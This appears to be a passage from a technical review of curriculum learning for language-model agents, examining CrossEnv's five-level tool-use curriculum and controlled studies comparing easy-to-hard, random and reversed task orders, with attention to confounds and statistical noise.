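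Nie and colleagues also tested a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld. After training on tasks with reference solutions of at most 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks in that range but only 5 of 30 at tasks with 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks also came from different task families, so length was not the only difference.

Training on a mixture of lengths did not help overall. The model's agreement with the reference actions in correct states rose from 69.8% to 81.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks on its own, falling from 46 to 27 of 90 attempts. The two training sets also differed in variety, and Nie and colleagues chose the checkpoints differently, so the difference in results can't be attributed to short versus mixed training alone.

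A more direct test would be to train one model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning on the same four-operation workflows, then run both on sixteen-operation workflows with each display. If both failed only when all tables were visible, the display would be the main obstacle. If only the supervised model failed, the training method would matter more.

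## A five-level tool-use curriculum tested stage by stage

Yu and colleagues ran most of the checks described so far on CrossEnv, their curriculum for tasks that span several online services. They followed one model through every stage, tested models on new combinations of services and on longer tasks, and compared the curriculum with mixed training. The results are fairly good evidence that the whole curriculum improves agents, but they rarely show which stage was responsible.

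### The five levels

Each level is defined by how many services a task involves, whether those services belong to one business domain or several, and whether the agent has to ask a user questions.

| Level | Services | Business domains | User to question | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | One | No | Supervised fine-tuning |
| 2 | Two | One | No | GRPO |
| 3 | Three or more | One | No | GRPO |
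| 4 | Three or more | Several | No | GRPO |
| 5 | Three or more | Several | Yes | GRPO |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 have 579, 620 and 600 training tasks. That leaves 1,155 of the 2,954 training records for levels 1 and 5.

The tasks cover ten business domains, including travel, finance and health. A level 3 task might combine flights, hotels and restaurants, and a level 4 task might also require the agent to record the trip's cost in an accounting service. At level 5, the instruction leaves out facts that only the user knows, such as which evening the traveller is free. The agent can ask up to three questions, and another language model answers as the user.

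Level 5 differs from level 4 mainly by adding the questions. Level 3 differs more from level 2, because its tasks have more services and a larger interaction budget.

### Building and checking the tasks

All the services are simulated. Yu and colleagues started from descriptions of 801 real services that offer tools to language models and 682 documents describing procedures for agents to follow. For each one, a research agent looked up how the service works, and a second agent built a small database for it.

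A graph then records which kinds of object each tool connects. A hotel search leads from a city to a hotel, and a room reservation links a person to a hotel. If a weather service also has a tool that takes a city, the graph connects the two services through "city". The generator picks a connected part of the graph and sets a goal that makes later actions depend on earlier results. It also aligns the databases, since a hotel might otherwise have one address in the booking service and another in the map service.

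For each task, the generator runs a reference solution and writes a program that checks the outcome. Yu and colleagues keep the task only if replaying the reference solution from a fresh start satisfies every check and an agent with only the instruction and the tools succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

Requiring two successes removes broken tasks but also many hard ones. A task that this agent solves half the time has an 81% chance of passing, while one that it solves 10% of the time has only an 8% chance. GRADUS, the generator that works from an environment's written rules, takes extra steps to recover such tasks. In CrossEnv, the structure of the tasks gets more complicated from level to level, but the filter probably narrows the differences in difficulty.

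The checks seem sound. In a sample of 100 level 5 tasks, every reference solution ran and earned full marks. On smaller subsets, leaving out a required action prevented full marks, while changing the order of lookups did not.

### A reward for partial progress

CrossEnv does not use a sparse reward. Its reward at the end of an attempt is

R = 0.85 · ΔP − 0.20 · ΔV − 0.01 · n + bonus

Here ΔP is the increase in the weighted share of task checks that pass, ΔV is the increase in the share of constraints the agent has violated, and n is the number of invalid actions. The bonus is 0.10 for complete success, plus up to 0.05 for finishing in few turns.

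Suppose a trip has six equally weighted checks, none of which passes at the start. An attempt that satisfies five and breaks no constraints gets 0.71, one that satisfies two gets 0.28, and a complete success gets at least 0.95. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some attempts satisfy more checks than others.

Motwani and colleagues' theory treats partial credit and a curriculum as separate remedies for sparse rewards. Yu and colleagues use both, so their results don't test the theoretical case for a curriculum alone. Any benefit from the order of levels must be in addition to what partial credit already provides.

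### From stage to stage

Yu and colleagues tracked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from before training to the end of level 5, on test sets that stayed the same throughout. They measured:

- the share of required tools that the agent called
- the share of tasks in which it acted in every required service
- the share of required tools that it called in the later part of a workflow
- the share of final-state checks that passed, such as whether the right reservation exists
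- a composite score for questioning the user

They plot these scores without printing the values, so the results show the direction of each change but not its size. Supervised fine-tuning at level 1 improved basic tool use. The next stages made the agent more likely to act in all the required services and to carry out later steps.

At level 3, the agent called more of the required tools but passed fewer of the final-state checks. This can happen because a call counts even if its inputs are wrong. For example, an agent that books a table for 18:00, before the flight has landed, has called the restaurant tool but made the wrong reservation. Wrong inputs explain why extra calls might not help, but not why the agent passed fewer checks. It may have made more wrong changes as it attempted more of each task, or the drop may be due to chance.

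The agent passed more final-state checks at levels 4 and 5. Tasks across several domains may have taught it to get the details right, or it may just have needed more training after level 3. Training an agent for the same extra time on level 3 tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Some tool-use scores fell slightly in later stages, but the agent kept most of its gains. Although each stage trains only on its own level, a task with three services still requires most of the skills needed for a task with two, which probably limits forgetting.

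These curves measure kinds of behaviour and don't divide the tasks by level, so they are not a stage-by-level table. If success on level 4 tasks rose mostly during the level 2 stage, as success on long chains did in h1, readers could not tell from the curves.

The user-interaction score, which improved at level 5, is also hard to interpret. It covers 40 tasks and adds up three counts: tasks where the agent asked a relevant question (n_q), tasks where it used the reply correctly (n_u), and tasks where it passed every check (n_s).

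Score = 100 · (n_q + n_u + n_s) / 40

The maximum score is 300. An agent that asked a good question in every task but ignored all the answers would score 100. A rise of 10 points could mean that the agent completed four more tasks, or that it asked something relevant in four more tasks and still failed them.

### New pairs of familiar services

The seen and unseen test sets each contain 150 tasks from 30 pairs of services. The agent trained on both services in each unseen pair, but never on the two together, even as part of a larger group. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. Success means passing every check in a task, while each of the other columns covers only one kind of check.

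| Model | Pairs | Success | Final answer | Final state | Information retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Seen | +6.7 | +22.2 | +37.5 | +40.7 |
| 1.7B | Unseen | +5.3 | +11.1 | 0.0 | +38.9 |
| 4B | Seen | +30.0 | +32.2 | +48.5 | +43.7 |
| 4B | Unseen | +24.0 | +22.5 | +26.9 | +33.7 |
| 8B | Seen | +28.0 | +26.4 | +30.4 | +44.3 |
| 8B | Unseen | +16.0 | +13.0 | +14.6 | +34.3 |

On unseen pairs, the two larger models solved 36 and 24 more tasks out of 150, which is too many to put down to chance. These agents did more than memorise how particular services fit together.

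After training, the smallest model solved ten more tasks on seen pairs and eight more on unseen ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran software-repair agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choices. The gain of eight tasks out of 150, or 5.3 points, could therefore be noise, depending on how many tasks the model solved before training. If it solved none, eight successes would be hard to explain by chance, but if it solved 20%, the standard error of the gain would be almost 5 points.

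On new pairs of services, the 4B and 8B models kept about three-quarters of their gain in retrieving information, but only about half of their gain in producing the right final state. Looking things up in two services seems to transfer better than making correct changes in them. The separate columns include only tasks for which both the trained and untrained models received the relevant score, so they may cover fewer than 150 tasks.

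The 8B model gained 12 points less on unseen pairs than on seen ones, twice the gap for the 4B model. The 8B model may have relied more on pairs it had practised. But if the untrained model solved about a tenth of each set, the standard error of that 12-point difference would be about 6 points. It would be larger if tasks from the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. The two sets also contain different tasks, which may not be equally hard.

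This test has two larger limitations as evidence about the later stages. Yu and colleagues compared only the untrained models with the fully trained ones, so the results don't show when the models became able to handle new pairs. The tasks also involve only pairs of services, which the agent first practised at level 2. In principle, the whole gain could date from that stage. The test has no unseen combinations of three or more services, where the later levels ought to help most.

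### Workflows longer than any in training

Yu and colleagues tested length generalisation stage by stage, from level 1 to level 4. Reference solutions in the training data for these tests have at most 14 tool calls. The two test sets have 40 tasks each, with reference solutions of 16 to 18 calls in one and 24 to 28 in the other.

The 4B and 8B models improved on both sets between level 1 and level 4, but the 1.7B model declined on longer tasks late in training. Yu and colleagues give these results only as curves, as they do the 8B model's other scores.

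The score is the average share of checks passed, so an agent that passed eight of ten checks in every task would score 80% without completing a single task. Yu and colleagues therefore caution that the test doesn't establish that agents can reliably complete much longer workflows.

The score can also rise without any progress beyond the training length. In a task of 28 calls with evenly spread checks, an agent could go from 0% to 50% by learning to do the first 14 calls correctly. That would be an improvement, but not length generalisation. Reporting the checks from the first 14 calls separately from the rest would show whether the agent had improved beyond the training length, and so would reporting the number of tasks completed.

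### The comparison with mixed training

To test the schedule, Yu and colleagues trained a second 8B model on levels 2 to 4 mixed together. Both runs started from the same level 1 checkpoint and used the same tasks. The curriculum run used 243.04 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and the mixed run used 238.85. On 180 validation tasks, the curriculum run had a higher success rate at every level.

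The curriculum run did better than the mixed run even on level 2 tasks, which it had stopped practising two stages earlier, while the mixed run practised them until the end. This is some evidence against serious forgetting. The size of the advantage is less certain. If the 180 tasks divide evenly, each level has 60, and with success rates near 30% a difference at one level would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

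The two runs used almost equal compute, but the curriculum run collected more attempts per GPU-hour. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because its early tasks were shorter, which would be a practical advantage of starting with easy tasks. However, the two runs also spread the work across GPUs differently, which can change that rate too.

The batch sizes also differed. The curriculum updated the model after every 128 attempts, and the mixed run after every 192. The curriculum also used more attempts in total, so it must have made more than one and a half times as many updates. A mixed run with the smaller batch size might have closed part of the gap.

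Yu and colleagues acknowledge these differences and report another in the settings for the reference model. This is an earlier version of the model, and training penalises the current version for drifting from it. They do not say how the settings differed, but the difference could matter because a staged run restarts several times. Each restart in CrossEnv resets the optimiser, and a restart can also replace the reference model with a more recent version.

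Restarts can help even when the tasks stay the same. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model until its validation scores began to fall. They reset the optimiser and the reference model, then resumed with the same tasks and settings, and the scores started improving again. Their penalty for drifting from the reference model had a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the one in CrossEnv, so a weak penalty does not rule out this effect.

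Theory gives a reason to expect this. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning with a fixed reference model can take exponentially many steps, even if the starting model often produces the best answer. Repeatedly updating the reference avoids the problem in the simplified models they study. Part of CrossEnv's advantage over mixed training could therefore come from restarting, regardless of task order. A mixed run with restarts at the same points would test this.

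*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes another tool-use curriculum that appears to help. When training used the highest difficulty from the start, performance fell, especially on multi-turn tasks. But that run had no easy tasks, so it shows that easy tasks are useful but doesn't show that they need to come first.

### What the later stages taught

The best evidence that multi-service tasks teach something new comes from a different comparison. Yu and colleagues took one 8B checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with reinforcement learning on either single-service or multi-service tasks. They then tested both resulting models on τ²-Bench (customer service), DeepPlanning (shopping under constraints) and Claw-Eval (general assistant work).

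| Measure | Untrained | After fine-tuning | Then single-service tasks | Then multi-service tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 14.4% | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| DeepPlanning | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 11.5% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Reuses earlier results correctly | 6.7% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Completes later steps | 23.3% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Meets all goals together | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

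The fourth row comes closest to the skill a trip planner needs, which is taking the arrival time from one service and using it correctly in another. Practice on single services did not teach this skill and may have made it worse, while practice on several services improved it. The numbers are small, however. The percentages in the last three rows fit a sample of 60 cases, so the fourth row would represent four successes for the untrained model, one after practice on single services, and seven after practice on several.

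The benchmark scores are mixed. The multi-service run beat the single-service run by one task out of 120 on DeepPlanning and by nine out of 195 on Claw-Eval. On τ²-Bench, it only recovered what fine-tuning had lost. After all five levels, the main 8B model still solved only 2 of the 25 tasks that require coordination across services in VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as food delivery.

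The experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning on multi-service tasks improves coordination, and that some of the improvement carries over to new pairs of services. They provide weaker evidence that the schedule beat mixed training because of its order. They do not show that levels 3 and 4 each taught a harder skill than the level before, and the evidence for level 5 comes mainly from the composite interaction score.

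Yu and colleagues could check much of this without training another model, by running the checkpoint from each stage on the 300 pair tasks and on a similar set with seen and unseen combinations of three services. If the level 2 checkpoint matched the final one on new pairs but fell well behind on new groups of three, the later stages would have taught the agent something it had not learned from pairs alone.

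## Controlled comparisons of easy-to-hard order with random order

CrossEnv's comparison with mixed training changed more than the order of the tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. Several studies since 2025 have come close to changing only the order, mostly on problems with a single written answer, and their results conflict.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The easy-to-hard and random-order runs should use the same tasks, each equally often. Otherwise the curriculum can do better just by selecting better data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of language-model pretraining, separated the effects of selection and order. It took the data that three curriculum runs had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models did better than models trained on a random sample of the full dataset, so selection helped. Models trained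 on the same data in curriculum order did better still, so order helped too.

Order made very little difference in another study. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trained reinforcement learning agents on sequences of six environments. When training was short, agents succeeded 10% of the time after randomly generated sequences and 13% after the same sequences sorted by complexity. Agents trained on a purpose-built curriculum succeeded 100% of the time, so most of the curriculum's advantage came from which environments it contained.

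The runs also need equal tuning. If a researcher tries three curriculum schedules and reports the best, random order should get three tries too, perhaps with different learning rates.

Each order needs several training runs with different random seeds. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. With five runs of each order, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) compared its curriculum with a single shuffled order and skipped two further seeds for lack of time. The curriculum scored higher at one step (0.322 to 0.258), and random order scored higher at another (0.387 to 0.322). More seeds could easily change these results.

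It helps to compare an easy-to-hard curriculum with hard-to-easy order as well as random order. If both sorted orders beat random order, the benefit comes from grouping similar tasks, not from starting with easy ones. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), reversing the curriculum lowered a small model's accuracy through most of training and removed the curriculum's late advantage. This is better evidence that the direction mattered than a comparison with random order alone.

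Even then, an easy-to-hard run has practised hard tasks just before the test, while a hard-to-easy run has practised easy ones. Ending every run with the same short period of mixed training would reduce the effect of this difference on test results.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal GPU-hours

Researchers can match two runs by number of updates, tokens or GPU hours. This choice can change which order performs better, because easy tasks are usually shorter.

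Suppose easy tasks take 5 turns and hard ones take 20, and each run makes 1,000 updates, with half of its attempts on easy tasks. The staged and random runs process the same number of turns. But if each update has to wait for the longest attempt in its batch, the staged run waits 5 turns for each of 500 updates and 20 turns for each of the other 500, or 12,500 turns in total. Nearly every batch in the random run contains a hard task, so that run waits about 20,000 turns. With the same GPU time, the staged run could make about 1,600 updates. Software that starts new attempts as soon as old ones finish would narrow this gap.

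Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ in their number of updates. If the curriculum spends three-quarters of its updates on easy tasks, its attempts average 8.75 turns, compared with 12.5 in the random run. At equal tokens, it gets over 1,400 updates for every 1,000 in the random run. A curriculum that matches random order at equal updates could therefore outperform it at equal tokens.

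GPU-hours matter most to developers because they pay for them. To learn whether easy tasks prepare a model for hard ones, researchers need to compare runs with the same number of updates on the same tasks. Reporting all three measures would let readers compare the cost of each order and judge whether the easy tasks helped.

### Arithmetic and logic puzzles

The most systematic negative result comes from puzzles whose difficulty the researchers controlled exactly. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, used three kinds:

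- **Chains of arithmetic.** Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 more than Alex. How much does Alex have? This takes two steps. Models trained on one to five steps and took tests of up to 18.
- **Sums.** Several people each own some phones, and the model adds them up. Models trained on 2 to 10 numbers and took tests of up to 19.
- **Knights and knaves.** Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model works out who is which from what they say about each other. Models trained on puzzles with three to six characters and took tests with up to ten.

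One study trained six models, from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, with both supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and GRPO. It compared five schedules with the same number of updates. One drew problems at random from all levels. Two went from easy to hard, either one level at a time or by adding levels to a growing pool. The other two went from hard to easy in the same two ways.

The table gives accuracy after GRPO on problems well beyond the training difficulty. The curriculum here trained on one level at a time.

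| Model | Chains of 11–18 steps: untrained | Random | Easy to hard | Sums of 16–19 numbers: untrained | Random | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training made a large difference for the Llama models, but the order never changed the score by more than two points. The curriculum was slightly ahead on chains and slightly behind on sums. With 128 test problems at each difficulty, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any schedule with either training method. The training method mattered more than the schedule. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes left models worse on the harder sums and logic puzzles than they had been before training.

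The easy-to-hard schedule also repeated its last level, so on the chains a third of its training problems had five steps, compared with a fifth under random order. The model trained on this schedule did no better, even though it had more practice on the hardest training level and ended on it. The reverse schedule gave similar results, although only a sixth of its problems had five steps and it ended on one-step problems.

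The logic-puzzle runs are weaker evidence because GRPO training on these puzzles improved the models less than training on the chains did, so there was less learning for the order to affect. According to the published settings, training lasted only about 40 batches on the puzzles, compared with about 190 on the chains.

Mordig and colleagues list several limits. Their puzzles have none of the ambiguity of real tasks, the models are of moderate size, and none of the schedules adapts to the model's progress. They fixed the amount of training, so they could have missed a curriculum that speeds up learning but leads to the same final accuracy. They matched the number of updates rather than the amount of computation, and long problems take more computation. Their error bars come from resampling the test problems, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

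### Gains that depend on the schedule

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports large gains from a curriculum called E2H Reasoner. It sorts tasks into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and changes the chance of drawing each level gradually, so that no level has to disappear abruptly. Its main schedule gives level k, at step t of T, the weight

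S(t, k) = exp(−(x_t − μ_k)² / 2σ²), with x_t = (t/T)^β · (K − 1)

K is the number of levels, and μ_k is the position of level k on a line: 0 for trivial, 1 for easy, 2 for medium and 3 for hard. The point x_t moves along this line during training, and the levels nearest to it get the most weight. A larger σ spreads training over more levels, and a smaller β moves training on from easy tasks sooner. With σ and β both set to 0.5, the model starts with 88% trivial tasks and 12% easy ones. A quarter of the way through training, x_t is 1.5, and almost all the tasks are easy or medium, in equal shares.

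The paper also tests a cosine schedule with no settings to tune. The schedule starts with 50% trivial, 33% easy, 17% medium and no hard tasks, and gradually reverses these shares.

The experiments use GRPO on Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange blocks; Countdown, where it combines given numbers to reach a target; and the MATH dataset. The table gives success on the hard level of each task, which is six-move plans in Blocksworld, five numbers in Countdown, and level 4 of 5 in MATH.

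| Model and schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 1.5B:** untrained | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Random order | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| **Llama 3.2, 3B:** untrained | 1.0% | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Random order | 38.9% | 47.9% | 22.0% |
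| One level at a time | 0.0% | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Gaussian, best of three settings | 44.1% | 46.5% | 32.3% |

The Gaussian schedule beat random order in five of the six comparisons. It also did much better on Countdown problems with six numbers, which is more than any training problem had. On these, Llama scored 24.3% with the Gaussian schedule and 2.7% with random order.

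However, the Gaussian figures are the best of three settings, while random order had only one. For the Qwen model, the three settings scored 18.9%, 41.0% and 17.1% on Countdown. On Blocksworld they scored 32.9%, 10.5% and 2.0%, so the best setting was different. For both models, the average Blocksworld score across the three settings was lower than the score for random order. The results show that some gradual schedules work very well, but a developer who picked one of the three settings without testing could easily have done worse than with no curriculum.

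The Gaussian schedule also changes how often each difficulty level appears. On Blocksworld, a run with both settings at 0.5 used about half as many trivial tasks and 44% more medium ones compared with random order. A shuffled run with the same number of tasks from each level would show how much of any gain came from order.

The cosine schedule provides that test, because over a full run it draws each level equally often, just as random order does. It scored higher than random order on MATH for both models, but lower for both on Blocksworld and Countdown, where it scored zero in three of the four cases. For a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it scored 52.0% on Blocksworld, compared with 38.3% for random order. Order had large effects, but the curriculum did not always do better.

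The paper attributes the failures to overfitting on trivial tasks. After training on one level at a time, Llama solved every one-move Blocksworld problem and none that needed two or more moves. A model that has learned to answer every problem with a single move will earn no reward on longer ones, so it can't learn from the later stages. The results are averages over three seeds, but the main tables don't show how much they varied between seeds.

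### When the measure of difficulty changes

A curriculum also depends on how its designer ranks the tasks. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of measure: the problem's own difficulty, how unlikely the text is according to the model, the gap between the model's scores for its top two choices of word, how uncertain its predictions are, and how much its correctness varies between attempts. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 20,000 mathematics examples, which were either shuffled or sorted by one of the measures in ascending or descending order.

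For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shuffled data gave 62.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The sorted runs varied widely:

| Measure used to sort the examples | Low values first | High values first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Surprise over the whole answer | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Confidence margin | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Uncertainty per token | 70.1% | 56.8% |
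| Variability between attempts | 63.3% | 61.0% |

Starting with the problems that need the most steps gave the best score, and starting with those the model was most certain about did almost as well. Even for one model on one test, whether "easy first" is good advice can therefore depend on what "easy" means. Jia and colleagues conclude that no order is best everywhere, and that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy works better depends on the model and the task.

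Some of the variation may come from the baseline, because the paper reports only one shuffled run per model. For the Mistral model, 18 of the 20 sorted runs beat the shuffled run on ASDiv, a set of word problems, but none beat it on MATH. Sorting in either direction seemed to help on one test and hurt on the other, but a shuffled run that happened to be weak on ASDiv and strong on MATH would produce the same pattern. Several shuffled runs would show whether the reported one was unusual.

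Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer a way to predict which order will work. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku, synthetic mathematics problems and programming tasks. They compared the curriculum, random order, and a mixture that replaced half of each curriculum stage with random examples.

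| Task | Curriculum | Half curriculum, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule did best on one test. On the Sudoku test, which had 1,000 puzzles, the curriculum beat random order by more than two standard errors. The other two tests had only 200 problems each, so those differences could be due to chance.

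To explain the pattern, Ding and Ye measure how much training on one level helps another. If g_j is the gradient of the loss on level j, a small training step on that level lowers the loss on level i by an amount proportional to g_i · g_j. A step on level i itself lowers it by an amount proportional to g_i · g_i. The ratio is what they call relative transfer:

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

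A value of 0.8 means that practice on level j improves performance on level i by 80% as much as direct practice would, and a negative value means that it makes performance on level i worse. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles strongly helped with easier ones, so training could end with hard puzzles without the model getting worse at easier ones. This transfer was much weaker in mathematics and programming, where some continued practice on easier tasks should matter more.

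They then built a sampler that recalculates these ratios every 25 steps and gives more practice to levels that don't benefit from training on the current level. It scored 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%, ahead of all three fixed schedules, though its lead on programming is two or three problems.

This analysis mainly explains forgetting. The case for starting with easy tasks depends on transfer in the other direction, from easy levels to hard ones, but Ding and Ye don't use that transfer to explain the three results. The ratio would also be difficult to apply to agents trained with GRPO, because it is undefined for any level where every attempt fails and the rewards therefore give no gradient.

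### A long search learned in small steps

A curriculum succeeds most clearly on a task with far more levels. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* trains models to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model might have to prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother from facts about both sides of Alice's family. It must trace the possible lines of descent far enough to see which one leads to Eve. The lookahead is the number of steps it has to search before it can choose the next step of the proof.

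At each stage, the curriculum draws lookaheads evenly from 1 up to a maximum. It raises the maximum once the model answers 98% of recent training examples correctly. A generator supplies new examples without limit, so the model can't pass this threshold by memorising a fixed set of questions. Because every stage includes the shorter lookaheads, the model keeps practising what it learned earlier.

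For maximum lookaheads from 96 to 128, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 98% accuracy with or without the curriculum, but it needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much compute without it. The run without a curriculum stalled only at a maximum lookahead of 256, with accuracy near 45%.

The size of the jump between stages also mattered. Training stalled at 128 when the maximum rose by 64 at a time, and at 192 when it rose by 32. With jumps of 8 or 16, training reached 256 within the compute budget, but with jumps of 1 it was too slow and reached only 145. As Bu and colleagues' theory suggests, one overly large jump can undo the benefit of a curriculum.

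Progress also slowed as lookahead increased. With jumps of 1, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 75, and the last five stages took 42% of its total compute. Curves fitted to progress level off at about 82 for this model, 51 for a smaller Pythia model and 235 for a larger one. These ceilings are extrapolations, and they apply to this training method. The Qwen model's fitted ceiling of 324 is well beyond any lookahead it reached.

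The two runs use the same amount of compute but train on different mixtures of problems. The curriculum starts with examples that have short lookaheads and few invented words, while the other run draws from the full range throughout. The curriculum run probably also sees more problems, since short ones use less compute. Growing the vocabulary along with the lookahead was itself helpful. Within the same budget, the model reached a lookahead of 128 that way and 96 with the full vocabulary from the start. Training a new model on the curriculum's own examples in shuffled order would isolate the effect of order.

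### Why the results differ

According to the theory of sparse rewards, curricula should help most when the untrained model almost never solves the hard tasks. Some results are consistent with this. With the smaller Qwen model, E2H Reasoner improved most over random order on Countdown, which the model almost never solved before training, and improved only slightly on MATH. Easy-to-hard order gave no gain on the arithmetic chains, where even the weakest model in the table above solved 39% of five-step problems before training.

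But Mordig and colleagues' experiment with sums is a counterexample. The smallest Llama model initially solved 4% of the sums with ten numbers, the hardest in its training set. After training in random order it solved 94%, the same as with the curriculum. The result seems to depend on whether the random mixture contains tasks just beyond the model's current ability. A sum of seven numbers is only slightly harder than a sum of six, so random training can produce its own easy-to-hard progression, as Huang and colleagues' theory of implicit curricula predicts.

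The number of levels may explain more. With five levels, a fifth of a random batch comes from the level the model is ready to learn next. With lookaheads up to 256, only 3% of the examples have a lookahead of 8 or less, so a model early in training gets few examples it can learn from. This fits Motwani and colleagues' estimate that mixed training slows down in proportion to the number of lengths. It would also explain why the curriculum's advantage was modest up to a lookahead of 128 but decisive at 256.

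Model size explains little of the variation in these results, and what a model learned in pretraining seems to matter more. Mordig and colleagues found no pattern across models from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. In the E2H experiments, two 3-billion-parameter models started at 1% on hard Blocksworld tasks. After training with the cosine schedule, Qwen2.5 scored 52% and the other model scored zero. When trained on hard tasks alone, Qwen2.5 reached 72.4%, higher than with any curriculum, and the other model again scored zero. Larger Pythia models reached greater lookaheads than smaller ones, but the much smaller Qwen3 model outperformed most of the Pythia models.

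The type of training also doesn't explain why some curricula helped and others didn't. The lookahead curriculum worked with supervised fine-tuning, while Mordig and colleagues found no benefit with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every example in supervised fine-tuning has a correct answer, so the lookahead curriculum can't have worked by making rewards less sparse. A curriculum can apparently also help a model learn a long computation that is hard to pick up all at once.

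The results probably conflict partly because the comparisons were set up differently. The two most favourable results came from comparisons in which the curriculum could also change the mixture of tasks, and one of these used the best of three schedules. When both orders had equal totals at each difficulty level, as with the cosine schedule, the results were mixed.

### What carries over to agents

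Task order is more likely to help or hurt when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning than when a model is trained by supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples stay the same whatever their order. An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own attempts, so the order of tasks also changes the data it learns from. An early habit can then persist because the agent never tries anything else, as probably happened with the one-move plans in Blocksworld.

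Most agent curricula have only a few levels. Three levels in a mixed run, as in CrossEnv, would each get about a third of the training. If the number of levels slows mixed training down, such an agent should need at most about three times as much training as it would in easy-to-hard order, provided that the levels are close enough in difficulty for each to prepare the agent for the next. Easy-to-hard order could save more training in a curriculum with dozens of task lengths.

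The compute needed per task also varies more for agents. A hard task can take many times as many turns as an easy one, so a comparison at equal GPU-hours favours the staged run more than it would for short written answers.

There is less direct evidence from language-model agents. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on its own successes as it worked through ALFWorld. The agent's success rate was 78.3% with tasks in the benchmark's usual order, compared with 78.7% and 78.2% in two shuffled orders. None of these orders ran from easy to hard, but the result suggests that arbitrary changes in task order make little difference in that setting.

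In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), order seemed to matter, and the planned curriculum did worst. Agents played a series of simpler cooperation games before a final one, where their average payoff was 154 tokens after the full curriculum, 182 after a scrambled version and 212 with no earlier games. With about 30 trials of each, the gap between the full and scrambled curricula is more than two standard errors. Agents that had played the earlier games stopped cooperating sooner, so the easier games may have taught them to expect selfish play. This suggests that an easier task can teach a habit that is wrong for a harder one, but it is weak evidence about longer tasks because the games differ mainly in their incentives, not in length.

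The closest tests on long tasks come from CrossEnv and from Kim, Bae and colleagues, who found that random starting points worked about as well as moving the start steadily backwards. Neither study included repeated runs in all three orders (easy-to-hard, random and hard-to-easy).

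## Evidence from transcripts, examples and training curves

Because a success rate does not show how an agent succeeds, curriculum papers often add other evidence that a later stage taught a new skill. They print transcripts (trajectories in readable form) from before and after a stage, describe a new behaviour such as planning or recovery from errors, or plot a reward that rises when a stage begins. This evidence is much stronger when the paper also counts how often the behaviour occurs.

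### Three published examples

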